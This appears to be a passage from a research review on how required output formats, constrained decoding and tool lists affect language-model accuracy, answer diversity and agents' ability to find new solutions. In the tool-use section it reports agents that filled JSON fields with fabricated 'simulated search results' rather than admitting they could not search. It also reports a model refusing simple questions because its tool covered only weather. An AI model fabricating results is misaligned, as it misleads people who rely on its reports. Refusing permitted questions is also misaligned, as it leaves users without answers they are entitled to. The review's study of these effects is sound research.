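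Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid answers, known as rejection, would give the exact proportions. This takes about ten attempts per valid answer in the "a" and "b" example, and could take far more for a long or intricate format. Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to get close to the exact proportions with less computation. The goal, as *AdapTrack* (2025) formalises it for a related method, is to preserve the unconstrained model's ratio between any two valid answers. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Park and colleagues' method reaches this goal only asymptotically, getting closer as sampling continues. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask on, so that the model can adapt to it.

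### The request costs more than the enforcement

These repairs are worth making only if the mask causes much of the harm. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started a dispute over this by reporting that strict formats could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could help with classification. That November, .txt, the company that makes the constrained decoding library Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair, likening it to showing that one programming language is slower than another by writing terrible code in it. The company had a commercial interest, but its objection was reasonable, since harm caused by a bad prompt can be mistaken for harm caused by the format. The models in that exchange are now long out of date.

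In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave a model the same prompt with and without the mask, and compared both results with an answer with no required format. Any loss without the mask must come from the request, and any further loss with it comes from enforcement. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The other four were available only through their developers' services.

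For the six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those, the effect was already present without enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

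The average loss from enforcement is low, but the losses in mathematics are larger. Averaged over the six models, requiring JSON lowered mathematics scores by about 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it, and requiring XML lowered them by 6.9 and 10.3. One reason may be that the XML grammar, which was meant to control only presentation, also restricted the model's reasoning. It banned the less-than and greater-than signs there because XML uses them to mark tags, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way.

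All four formats had a place for reasoning, but models often reasoned less fully in them than in free text, which may be why merely asking for a format does harm. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and the median difference over all cases was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had changed the length most, in either direction. Overall, when asked for a format, models gave wrong answers to about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Some of those changes must be due to chance, because Lee and colleagues sampled only one answer per question, at a temperature that makes answers vary.

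Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, were on average 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate when the format was only requested than in free text. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the newer models did better because they were trained on structured output or because they are more capable in general, but their results show that the loss is avoidable.

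Enforcing a format could still reduce accuracy sharply. With an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would proceed to solve the problem, and never did the calculation. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, so the problem is specific to GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues think that model's training on structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

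### When a format breaks a bad habit

A few results support the view that constraints channel effort. When Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model, answered logic puzzles freely, it tended to start with a table and fill it in before reasoning through the clues. Its early guesses then led to further errors. Requiring JSON prevented the table and gave the model a field for reasoning in sequence, which raised its accuracy by about 8 points. Another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, answered 16% of the puzzles with a guess and no reasoning when no format was required. A format with a required reasoning field stopped it from doing so.

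In both cases the format removed a poor default way of working rather than a poor default answer. GPT-5.4 nano also gained between 7 and 14 points on these puzzles when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues read 100 of its improved answers and found that most of the answers it had given without a format contained real reasoning errors. But the gains did not extend to science or mathematics, and the open models lost accuracy far more often than they gained it.

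*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggests that results are mixed because formatting uses some of a model's capacity, which hurts only models already close to their limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whether it answered in JSON or freely, while the smaller Haiku scored 36 points lower with JSON. A prose prompt with the same information as the JSON instructions did much less harm to Haiku, so the length of the instructions was not the main problem. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, so the size of the effect depends on the task. If the explanation is right, a format should do the most harm on problems a model can only just solve. Those are also the problems on which people want agents to find something new, but neither study tested open problems.

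### Reason first, format afterwards

The accuracy loss from a required format mostly disappears when the model reasons first and formats afterward. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, the model answered freely, then converted its answer to the required format in a second call. This raised accuracy significantly over the single-step format in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer, which raised accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

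The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but that matters little for an agent working on the slow web page. The agent could investigate and reason in ordinary text, then write a JSON report only after deciding what to change.

Writing tasks are more relevant to novelty because they have no single right answer. Lee and colleagues gave models 500 open-ended writing tasks and had another model grade the results out of 100. Five models scored between 4.8 and 15.7 points lower when they had to write in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, than when they wrote freely. The markup itself might have lowered the grades, so they removed it and had the remaining prose graded again. The scores were still between 4.0 and 16.1 points lower, so most of the loss came from the writing itself.

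Losses fell to between 0.5 and 7.0 points when models wrote freely and then converted their answers to the required format. Hidden reasoning did not help, with losses of 6.5 to 18.6 points. A model can work out a mathematics answer in a scratchpad and then copy it into a field, but it still has to compose an essay in the required format. A required format may also reduce useful novelty in a design or research plan when the wording and the idea develop together. However, the graders judged quality, and an essay can be good without being novel, so this evidence concerns only usefulness.

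### What a mask cannot do

A proof published in October 2026 helps to explain why enforcement does so little harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, distinguish three types of constraint that a mask can enforce:

- Format constraints fix the structure, such as a JSON object with one field called "answer".
- Validity constraints also rule out answers that cannot be right, for example by requiring a whole number between 0 and 999.
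- Reasoning constraints control the working, for example by making the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

In the terms used for agents, the first two are output constraints and the third is a process constraint.

The proof concerns the final answer and holds the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the expected format fixed. It assumes that the mask permits the correct answer, y*. Under the mask, the probability of y* is p(y*) divided by Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T, where Z_t is the share of the model's probability at step t that falls on permitted tokens. Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the chance of the correct answer. The chance goes up if the mask blocks a token that the model might otherwise have written at any of these steps.

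The "a" and "b" example follows this rule. Masking raises the probability of the valid answer that starts with "b" from 9% to 10%, and of the one that starts with "a" from 0.9% to 90%, so the correct answer becomes more likely whichever one it is. But exact conditioning would have given the "b" answer 91% instead of 10%. The proof only compares masking with no masking, so masking can still greatly distort the relative probabilities of the valid answers.

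The argument also applies to a solution that is rare but better than the other correct ones. A mask can't make such a solution less likely as long as the format permits it and everything else stays fixed. If the "b" answer is that solution, the model's chance of finding it at least once in ten attempts is 61% without the mask and 65% with it.

The mask may still make the search more expensive. Ten free attempts contain about one valid answer on average, and a parser can discard the other nine with little computation. Ten masked attempts are all valid, so the evaluator must test all ten, about nine of which start with "a". If each test is a laboratory experiment, it is better to let the model write freely and reject invalid answers. Masking is better if model calls are the main cost.

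Nagy, Zhou and colleagues had proved a similar result in *ChopChop* (January 2026). They showed that, under two common sampling methods, constrained decoding keeps every valid output at least as likely as it was without the constraint, provided the software never blocks a token that could lead to a valid output. The guarantee does not cover beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them. Removing an invalid partial answer can make room for another that displaces the answer the model would have given.

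Two differences between the proof and Lee and colleagues' experiments could explain why enforcement lowered the open models' scores by 1.6 points. First, Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer in a broken format, which counts as wrong in the proof, so models without the mask could break the format and still score. Second, the mask in their experiments also acted on the reasoning, which is held fixed in the proof. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect is unpredictable when a mask excludes some good lines of reasoning along with bad ones.

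The proof's main assumption can also fail because of faulty software. The vendor .txt reports that two competing engines for constrained decoding can reduce a model's accuracy to below its unconstrained level. The company was testing its rivals' products, but an engine that blocks valid tokens would have this effect.

### Formats that contain a hint

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The table compares models that had to reason inside JSON with models that reasoned freely and then put only the answer in JSON. In every case, the mask enforced the format and required exactly four letters.

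| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Reasoning inside JSON made the two oldest models in the table perform worse, in at least one case much worse, while the newer ones lost little and one improved. The mask was on in both columns, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The prompt and the placement of the reasoning differed between the columns.

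With the prompt and format held fixed, the largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, from 53.6% to 71.0% for Llama 3 8B in the last column. Enforcing the JSON format alone left the score at 53.6%. The constraint helped in one case where a model correctly listed the last letters of Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca as o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". A mask that prevented the answer from ending before the fourth letter produced "oyaa".

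The gain depends on someone knowing in advance that the answer has four letters. The mask supplies that information, and the model works out the rest. Similar information is available for some other tasks. For example, a program must follow the rules of its language to work. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) enforced the required form of function calls on a model that fills in many positions of a text at once, and its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports that constraints that match the target language help a small model more than a large one. On an open problem, a constraint may rest on a wrong guess and exclude the best answer.

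Reasoning constraints gave less consistent results. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points. Developers would have to know which opening suits which model and task before relying on such a rule.

In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used a mask to ban the usual answers. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Models often break a ban in a prompt, but the mask guaranteed compliance. Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points, so the change of vocabulary left most of the judgements unchanged. Because the substitutes were different words for the same two answers, the experiment measured how much a ban lowers accuracy and did not test invention.

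### A format that takes away the tools

A format can do much more damage when an agent has to act before it answers. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that a business agent stopped using its tools whenever its developers required JSON output. They then tested seven models on tasks that needed outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. With tools available and no required format, every model called a tool in every run. Adding a JSON grammar made all six open-weight models stop calling tools altogether, but did not affect GPT-5.4 mini, the one closed model.

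Li and colleagues ran each condition only five times per model, but a fall from 100% to 0% in all six models is hard to attribute to chance. They also traced the cause through the software that ran the models. In the Qwen models, a tool call must start with a special marker that is not valid JSON. The grammar described only the final answer, so the mask blocked the marker and the model could not start a call.

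The agents did not report an error. One model returned correctly formatted answers with empty fields. Another filled a field with text it labelled as simulated search results, and in some runs the JSON contained a note that a search was needed. Telling the models to use the tools made no difference, and neither did a setting that was supposed to force tool calls. Further training on up to 6,000 examples also failed, because training changes the probabilities the model assigns and the mask then sets the relevant ones to zero.

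Li and colleagues suggest that the models may also give the format priority over the task. They cite the same failure in two serving programs as evidence that the models are partly responsible, but both programs enforce formats with masks, so the masks alone could explain the failure. To test the idea, they would have to request JSON in the prompt and leave the mask off.

This output constraint also acted as an input constraint, because it removed every tool the agent had. Without tools, an agent could not measure the slow web page or test a change, and more attempts would not help. Li and colleagues again solved the problem by separating the two stages. When they let the agent use its tools first and applied the grammar only to the final answer, it called tools in every run, typically five to eight times, and still produced valid JSON. A grammar that permits either a tool call or a final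 answer at each turn should also work, without a separate pass.

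## Does a required output format make answers more alike?

If tight constraints suppress useful novelty, a required format should make a model give the most common answers more often. If constraints channel it, a format might lead the model away from its default answer and towards less familiar ones. If the effect depends on what the constraint limits, a format that still allows every answer should hardly change which answers the model gives.

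Accuracy tests can't show which of these predictions is right, because they don't measure variety. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues point out in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) that responses to a maths problem may differ in strategy but should reach the same answer. Variety is easier to test with questions that have many equally good answers.

### How common is an answer?

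The latest version of *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." For that prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". For 20 of the test's categories, psychologists had earlier recorded the first answer that came to people's minds. On average across those categories, the most common answer made up 36% of people's replies and 69% of the models' replies. So models already give a narrow range of answers before anyone requires a format.

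*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested the effect of a required format on 31 of these prompts. Thirty named a category, such as fruit, tools or insects, and the last said only "Pick a word". Each model answered each prompt four times in plain chat and four times in each of five formats. Only the closing instruction changed, and nothing enforced the format. For JSON, the instruction was to reply only in JSON, with the answer in a field called "word".

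The main measure is answer-choice surprisal, which is how unexpected an answer is, given what all the other models answered:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (n + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers that any model gave. Adding 1 and V keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely.

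For "Pick a word" in plain chat, the other 43 models give 172 answers. About 71 of these are "serendipity", and there are 52 different words in all. A model that also says "serendipity" therefore scores −log₂(72/224), or about 1.6 bits. A word no other model gave scores −log₂(1/224), or about 7.8 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Parikh scores JSON answers only against other JSON answers, so a lower JSON score means the models agree more with one another in that format.

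### The same questions in JSON

Mean surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 in JSON, so a typical answer had a probability of about 29% among the other models' answers in chat and about 33% in JSON. This change is small but very unlikely to be chance. The change was much larger on "Pick a word", where "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of replies and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

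Requiring JSON mostly made the most common chat answers even more common. The top answer was the same in both formats in 28 of the 31 categories. The other three had only a weak favourite in chat. For insects, for example, "ant" made up 43% of the chat answers, while "butterfly" made up 60% of the JSON answers.

Considered individually, only six of the 44 models changed significantly, and all six moved towards the common answers. DeepSeek V3.2 changed most, falling from 2.63 bits to 1.32. An unusually high score tends to fall when remeasured, but Parikh calculates that this would account for only 0.05 bits. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 hardly changed, since they already gave mostly common answers. Thirteen models' scores rose, but a model's score can rise just because the others have converged. Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.56 bits even though its most frequent answer stayed the same in 24 of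 the 31 categories.

Surprisal compares models with each other, but a company that runs one model 20 times needs to know how much that model's own answers vary. Requiring JSON reduced that variation much less than it reduced the differences between models. In four replies to the same prompt, a model gave an average of about 1.7 different answers in chat and 1.6 in JSON. Four replies are too few to show whether a model's rarest answers disappeared.

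JSON also produced a few unusual answers. Parikh found 144 cases in which a model regularly gave something other than the common answer in chat, and sampled each case 20 more times in both formats. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 cases, mostly towards the common answer. But Claude Fable 5, which never said "cerulean" when asked for a colour in chat, said it every time in JSON. A developer who wants variety could therefore collect some proposals in prose and some in JSON.

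### Which formats narrow the answers?

Requiring JSON imposes a structure, calls for data instead of prose, and uses a format that models have been trained on heavily. The other four formats help to separate these possible causes. Two of them, YAML and CSV, are also common ways to store data, while another only puts square brackets around the answer.

| Format | Change in mean surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" as a share of "Pick a word" replies |
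|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The middle column includes only models that wrote the format correctly at least 90% of the time. Without this rule, formatting errors can be mistaken for originality. One of IBM's Granite models almost never produced valid CSV, and its invalid replies would have raised its score by 1.49 bits.

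Square brackets made answers more varied, so structure alone can't explain why JSON made them more alike. Most of JSON's effect came from the request. On the 36 models whose providers offer enforcement, mean surprisal fell from 1.79 bits in chat to 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON, and to 1.53 when the software also enforced it. Lee and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss in accuracy came from the request.

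Parikh concludes that training for tool use is probably the main source. Models learn to write JSON and XML when they call tools or return structured answers, whereas they mostly read YAML and CSV. But the last column of the table doesn't fit this explanation well, since YAML concentrated the "Pick a word" answers as much as JSON did. Parikh therefore thinks ordinary training text also contributes, because a field in a data file usually holds a standard value.

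The experiment can't measure the two contributions separately, because it does not compare the same model before and after tool training. It also used only one wording per format, and wording can matter a lot. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) changed only the name of the JSON field that held the model's reasoning, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 61% to 48%. In Parikh's experiment, all four data formats used the label "word", so the label can't explain why JSON and XML differed from YAML and CSV. The instruction for square brackets said "answer", which might explain some of the difference for that format.

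Some evidence on training comes from OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy from each training stage. For the census, Parikh asked each copy about 200 times in plain chat to pick a word. The copy from before fine-tuning never said "serendipity". After fine-tuning on example answers, the model said it 14% of the time. Those examples included calls to a made-up random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is consistent with the tool-use explanation, but it is only a correlation. Later training reduced the word's share to 2%.

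*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined 13 models from the same family on 15 tasks. The same training method reduced the variety of answers by different amounts depending on the data used in earlier training. The loss came from the models' weights rather than from writing out the reasoning step by step. If this holds more widely, dropping a required format will recover only part of the lost variety.

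### Layout rules and chat templates

An agent's proposals are more like ideas than single words. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. One prompt added a format rule that each idea should be a single sentence with "no titles or colons". With that prompt, the share of ideas that appeared only once in the whole collection was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the basic prompt. Average originality, scored by software from 1 to 5, was about the same (3.51 compared with 3.49).

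The count of unique ideas may overstate the loss, because ideas count as duplicates only when their wording matches. A model that can't put a title before each idea has fewer ways to phrase "build a miniature greenhouse", so exact duplicates become more common even if the range of uses stays the same. Haase and colleagues also report that ideas were less diverse in meaning under this rule, which suggests that wording doesn't explain the whole loss.

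All ten prompts required JSON, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of requiring it. But models could still produce more original ideas in JSON when prompted differently. Telling them to avoid generic ideas raised average originality to 3.81, and telling them they were the most creative person on the planet raised it to 3.89. With these two prompts, however, models gave fewer than half as many ideas.

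Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, studied the chat template, a different kind of format that leaves the form of the answer open. It is the set of markers that software puts around a prompt to show which text comes from the user and where the model's reply should begin. The researchers gave five small models nine tasks, such as finishing stories and recommending books, with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When one model had to write random news items, the template made nearly all of them about science. Even plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" reduced variety.

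Yun and colleagues also measured quality. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, had it answer each of 805 questions up to 32 times, and let another model pick the best answer. The template gave better results than the bare prompt however many answers there were to choose from. According to the argument from variation, more varied answers should help most when there are many attempts, but here the template's higher average quality mattered more. The bare prompt may have done badly only because it differed from the prompts used in training. Another version of the model, trained and tested on bare prompts, gave answers that were about as varied as the first version's bare-prompt answers and better than its template answers.

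*Invent a Dataset* (2026) reports that requirements on length, format, structure and persona made generated datasets up to 22% less diverse. Every competing system lost diversity, while the paper's own commercial product lost none. The result combines these requirements, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from format.

### Restoring variety inside a format

Asking for variety helps only a little. In the census, 44 models named 4 different fruits in response to the plain prompt and 12 in response to "Name an unusual fruit", but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers to the second prompt. Yun and colleagues added a request for creativity to the chat template, but on most tasks the answers were still less varied than with the bare prompt.

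Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, changed the decoding software instead. A grammar can be drawn as a map of positions, with a path for each permitted next character. The grammar for email addresses, for example, allows the name before the @ sign to be in quotation marks, but none of the 1,000 addresses from a small model under ordinary constrained decoding used them. The method works as follows:

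1. The software counts how often earlier answers took each path on the map.
2. Before each new token, it raises the scores of permitted tokens that lead along rarely used paths.
3. It reduces this bonus for tokens that return to a position the current answer has already visited many times. Without this step, the model tended to go round in circles and never finish.
4. It scales the bonus to the spread of the model's own scores, so that the bonus is large enough to matter.

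With this method, 1,000 email addresses covered 95% of the positions on the map, compared with 19% under ordinary constrained decoding. Without the method, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased coverage to only 23%. For short JSON records of a person's name, gender and age, the effective number of different records rose from about 15 to 56. The method slowed generation by about 11% on average.

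Luan and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety was useful by feeding the email addresses to a program that checks them. The more varied set exercised 59% of the program's code branches, compared with 46% for the ordinary set, so it would be more likely to expose a bug. But when the method was used on ordinary prose, with the only rule being to avoid one particular word, another model rated the text as much less natural.

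The variety here is in the form of the answer. Unusual forms help software testers, but they do little for an agent that reports its plan in a JSON field. That field accepts almost any text, so a plan to cache the page and a plan to reorganise the data follow nearly the same path through the grammar, and the software has no basis for favouring either one.

### From one word to a solution

A one-word answer shows what a model says when nothing depends on the choice. "Lantern" is no better or worse than "serendipity", so Parikh's results concern novelty but not usefulness. An agent that has to speed up a web page measures the page, and the measurements may give the agent a reason to choose something other than its default answer.

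The largest effect Parikh found would still matter if it carried over. On "Pick a word", the share of replies other than the favourite fell from 59% to 36%. If a required format made every alternative to caching rarer in the same proportion, the better solution would come up in about 0.6% of attempts instead of 1%. The chance of finding it in 20 attempts would fall from 18% to about 12%, and the agent would need 33 attempts to get back to 18%. The real loss is probably smaller, because the effect in most categories was much weaker and each model's own variety hardly changed. A team that runs several different models to get different ideas has more to lose, because JSON reduced the differences between models.

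Letting the agent answer in prose and converting the answer afterwards should avoid this loss, because the agent has already chosen its solution when the format applies. Reasoning before a formatted answer also protects accuracy, but it may not help variety. Parikh found that 22 of the 25 models in the census whose reasoning mode can be switched off gave more common answers in plain chat with it on. Mean surprisal fell from 2.10 bits without reasoning to 1.54 with it, a drop more than twice as large as the effect of JSON. On an engineering problem, though, the more common answer may also be more likely to work.

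## Do agents with fewer tools find fewer new solutions?

If tight constraints suppress useful novelty, an agent with fewer tools should find fewer new solutions because it can take fewer actions. If constraints channel novelty, an agent without its usual tool should look for a substitute and use it. If the effect depends on what the constraint limits, removing tools the agent doesn't need should do no harm, but removing a tool that a good solution requires should rule out that solution.

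Researchers have hardly tested these predictions directly, because most studies of tools score success rather than novelty. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that common benchmarks check only whether the agent completes the task. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) similarly complain in *Lomekwi* that tool-use benchmarks report a single success rate.

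### What a tool list permits and what it suggests

A tool list determines what an agent can do. It also changes what the agent is likely to do, because the names and descriptions of the tools are part of the prompt.

If the company with the slow web page removes the agent's database tool, the agent can no longer reach the better solution. Suppose the company instead adds a tool for caching pages. The agent could already cache a page by typing a few commands, so the tool doesn't let it do anything new. But the tool might make the model choose caching so often that the better solution drops from 1% of attempts to 0.5% (an invented figure). The chance of finding it in 20 attempts would then fall from 18% to about 10%, even though the agent has more tools than before.

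Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, isolated the effect of a tool list's wording and layout. They rewrote tool lists in up to 32 ways without changing what an agent could do, then gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks. Some rewrites merged many functions into one tool, with an extra field for choosing the function, while others split each tool into narrower ones. Success ranged from zero to 97% depending on the rewrite. The success rates of two closed models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, each varied by 32 percentage points, so the problem is not confined to old or small models.

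Merging all the tools cut the list to about 7% of its original length and lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models. Splitting tools made the list up to ten times as long but did little harm. The number of tools on a list is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it constrains an agent. Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent took exactly the expected actions, so an agent that reached the goal another way would have failed.

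### When a shorter list helps

Removing a tool can't give an agent new abilities, so if the agent succeeds more often with fewer tools, the shorter list must have helped it choose better among the remaining actions.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, describe a way to trim a list using the agent's own past work:

1. The agent handles a batch of similar requests, and the software records the outputs of its tools and its final answers.
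2. For each tool, the software deletes that tool's output from the record and measures how much less probable the same answer becomes.
3. It averages these drops over the batch and ranks the tools by the result.
4. It keeps only the top tools for later requests of the same kind.

The score in step 2, for tool s on one request, is

I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h without s)

Here y is the agent's answer, h is the record, and L is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the answer. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, though Zhang and colleagues used correct answers to decide how many tools to keep.

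In the main test, the full list had 15 tools, including eight distractors that no task required. The trimming method kept between 2.8 and 6.8 tools on average and beat the full list on all eight models, by 3.8 to 25.0 points. In another experiment, as the list grew from 30 tools to 240, accuracy with the full list fell to 34.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, while accuracy with the trimmed list stayed at 53.8% or above. All eight models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with a long list.

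The method could still prevent an agent from finding new solutions. It favours tools that supported the agent's earlier answers. An agent that nearly always fixes slow pages by caching them would probably keep its caching tool and lose its database tool. Its success rate might rise, but it could no longer find a better solution that needs the database tool.

Even one unneeded tool can make a model less accurate. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool, but only 63.5% when they had a related tool that could not answer the question, such as one for looking up astronomical data.

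Most of the models did not fail by calling the tool too often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% while calling it in only 7.8% of cases. It could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but with a weather tool on its list, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues think such models mistake the scope of a tool for a limit on what they may answer. This resembles design fixation, with the tool in place of the example picture. An agent that treated its tools this way might not mention a database it had no tool for.

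A short instruction telling the models that tools are optional and don't limit their answers raised the average to 88.0%. It also made GPT-OSS 20B use its tool less often when it needed one. The models are no longer current, and the effect of adding an unneeded tool varied greatly among them. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost nothing.

### When a needed tool goes missing

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of trimming the tool list badly. The table gives accuracy for three of their eight models.

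| Tools available | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 56.5% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Chosen from past work | 81.5% | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| Chosen by words in the descriptions | 10.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Chosen at random | 10.1% | 41.3% | 20.0% |
| None | 10.4% | 12.9% | 12.8% |

Many of these tasks need several tools in sequence, so the sequence fails if one is missing. If a task needs three particular tools out of 15, a random choice of five includes all three only about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also started some agents with an incomplete list of tools and let the list change as the agents worked. Accuracy rose sharply when an update added the missing tool.

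Developers can tell from past work which sequence of tools a routine request needs, but nobody knows that sequence yet for an open problem, so a developer who removes tools has to guess which ones the agent won't need.

In *Dynamic Harness Search*, Sagar, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted a program that designs agents, rather than an agent itself. For each question, the designer, a small model, builds a scaffold by adding agents, choosing their instructions and granting them tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash then runs the scaffold. They tested the designer on 500 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. It scored 69.4% with all its options, 67.9% when it could only grant tools and 60.3% when it could only choose instructions.

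Most of the 9.1-point loss probably came from unsuitable instructions rather than missing tools. The restricted designer could use only one coding agent, and the only four instructions available for that agent were about code and spreadsheets. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 67.9% on the full HotpotQA set by answering the questions directly, without tools.

A spreadsheet test from the same study is a clearer case. An agent passes only if it produces a correctly modified workbook, so methods that can only return text score zero.

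### Solutions in plain sight

Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents use what they come across. They took three existing benchmarks and placed a complete, correct solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it. In Terminal-Bench, agents do varied jobs on a Linux command line, and in SWE-bench Verified, they fix real bugs in open-source software. For both, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, agents do everyday errands in simulated apps, such as sending messages. The solution there was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

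Each agent made ten attempts at every task. An attempt counted as using the solution if the agent typed any command that referred to it, even just to read it. The ranges below cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. None of these is among the strongest models at the end of 2026.

| Benchmark | Attempts that saw the solution | Attempts that used it |
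|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues then varied the tools on SWE-bench Verified, running two models in two scaffolds, Terminus and SWE-agent. The Command A model here is a version fine-tuned on software tasks. Agents had either a plain command line or a command line and a file-editing tool. A command line can already edit files, so the extra tool hardly changes what an agent can do, and any effect should come mainly from how the tool changes the agent's behavior.

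| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved: command line only | Tasks solved: with editor | Solution used: command line only | Solution used: with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 46.9% | 50.9% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 12.0% | 48.6% | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| Command A, Terminus | 42.7% | 44.6% | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 25.2% | 35.2% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

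The editor raised success and reduced use of the planted solution in all four cases. Success also rose on the original benchmark, which has no planted solutions. The agents that did use the solution reached it after a similar number of steps (a median of 18 with the editor and 15 without), so the editor did not simply delay them. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing at once, while an agent without one has to examine its surroundings first. Command A's fine-tuning did not include the editor, so this behavior probably comes from earlier training.

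This is the best evidence that a shorter tool list can make an agent more open to the unexpected, as defenders of constraints would predict. But the agents with the shorter list also solved fewer tasks. The experiment measures whether agents notice useful information they weren't looking for, which invention often requires, but copying a planted solution isn't itself invention. In the web page example, an agent might notice a log file that lists the slowest database queries.

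Other changes made agents more attentive without removing a tool. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Newer models that reason more may therefore do better. Telling the agent to explore and examine every file before starting raised its use of the solution from 23% to 37%. The instruction also raised success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5% with one attempt, but only from 66.3% to 67.5% with ten.

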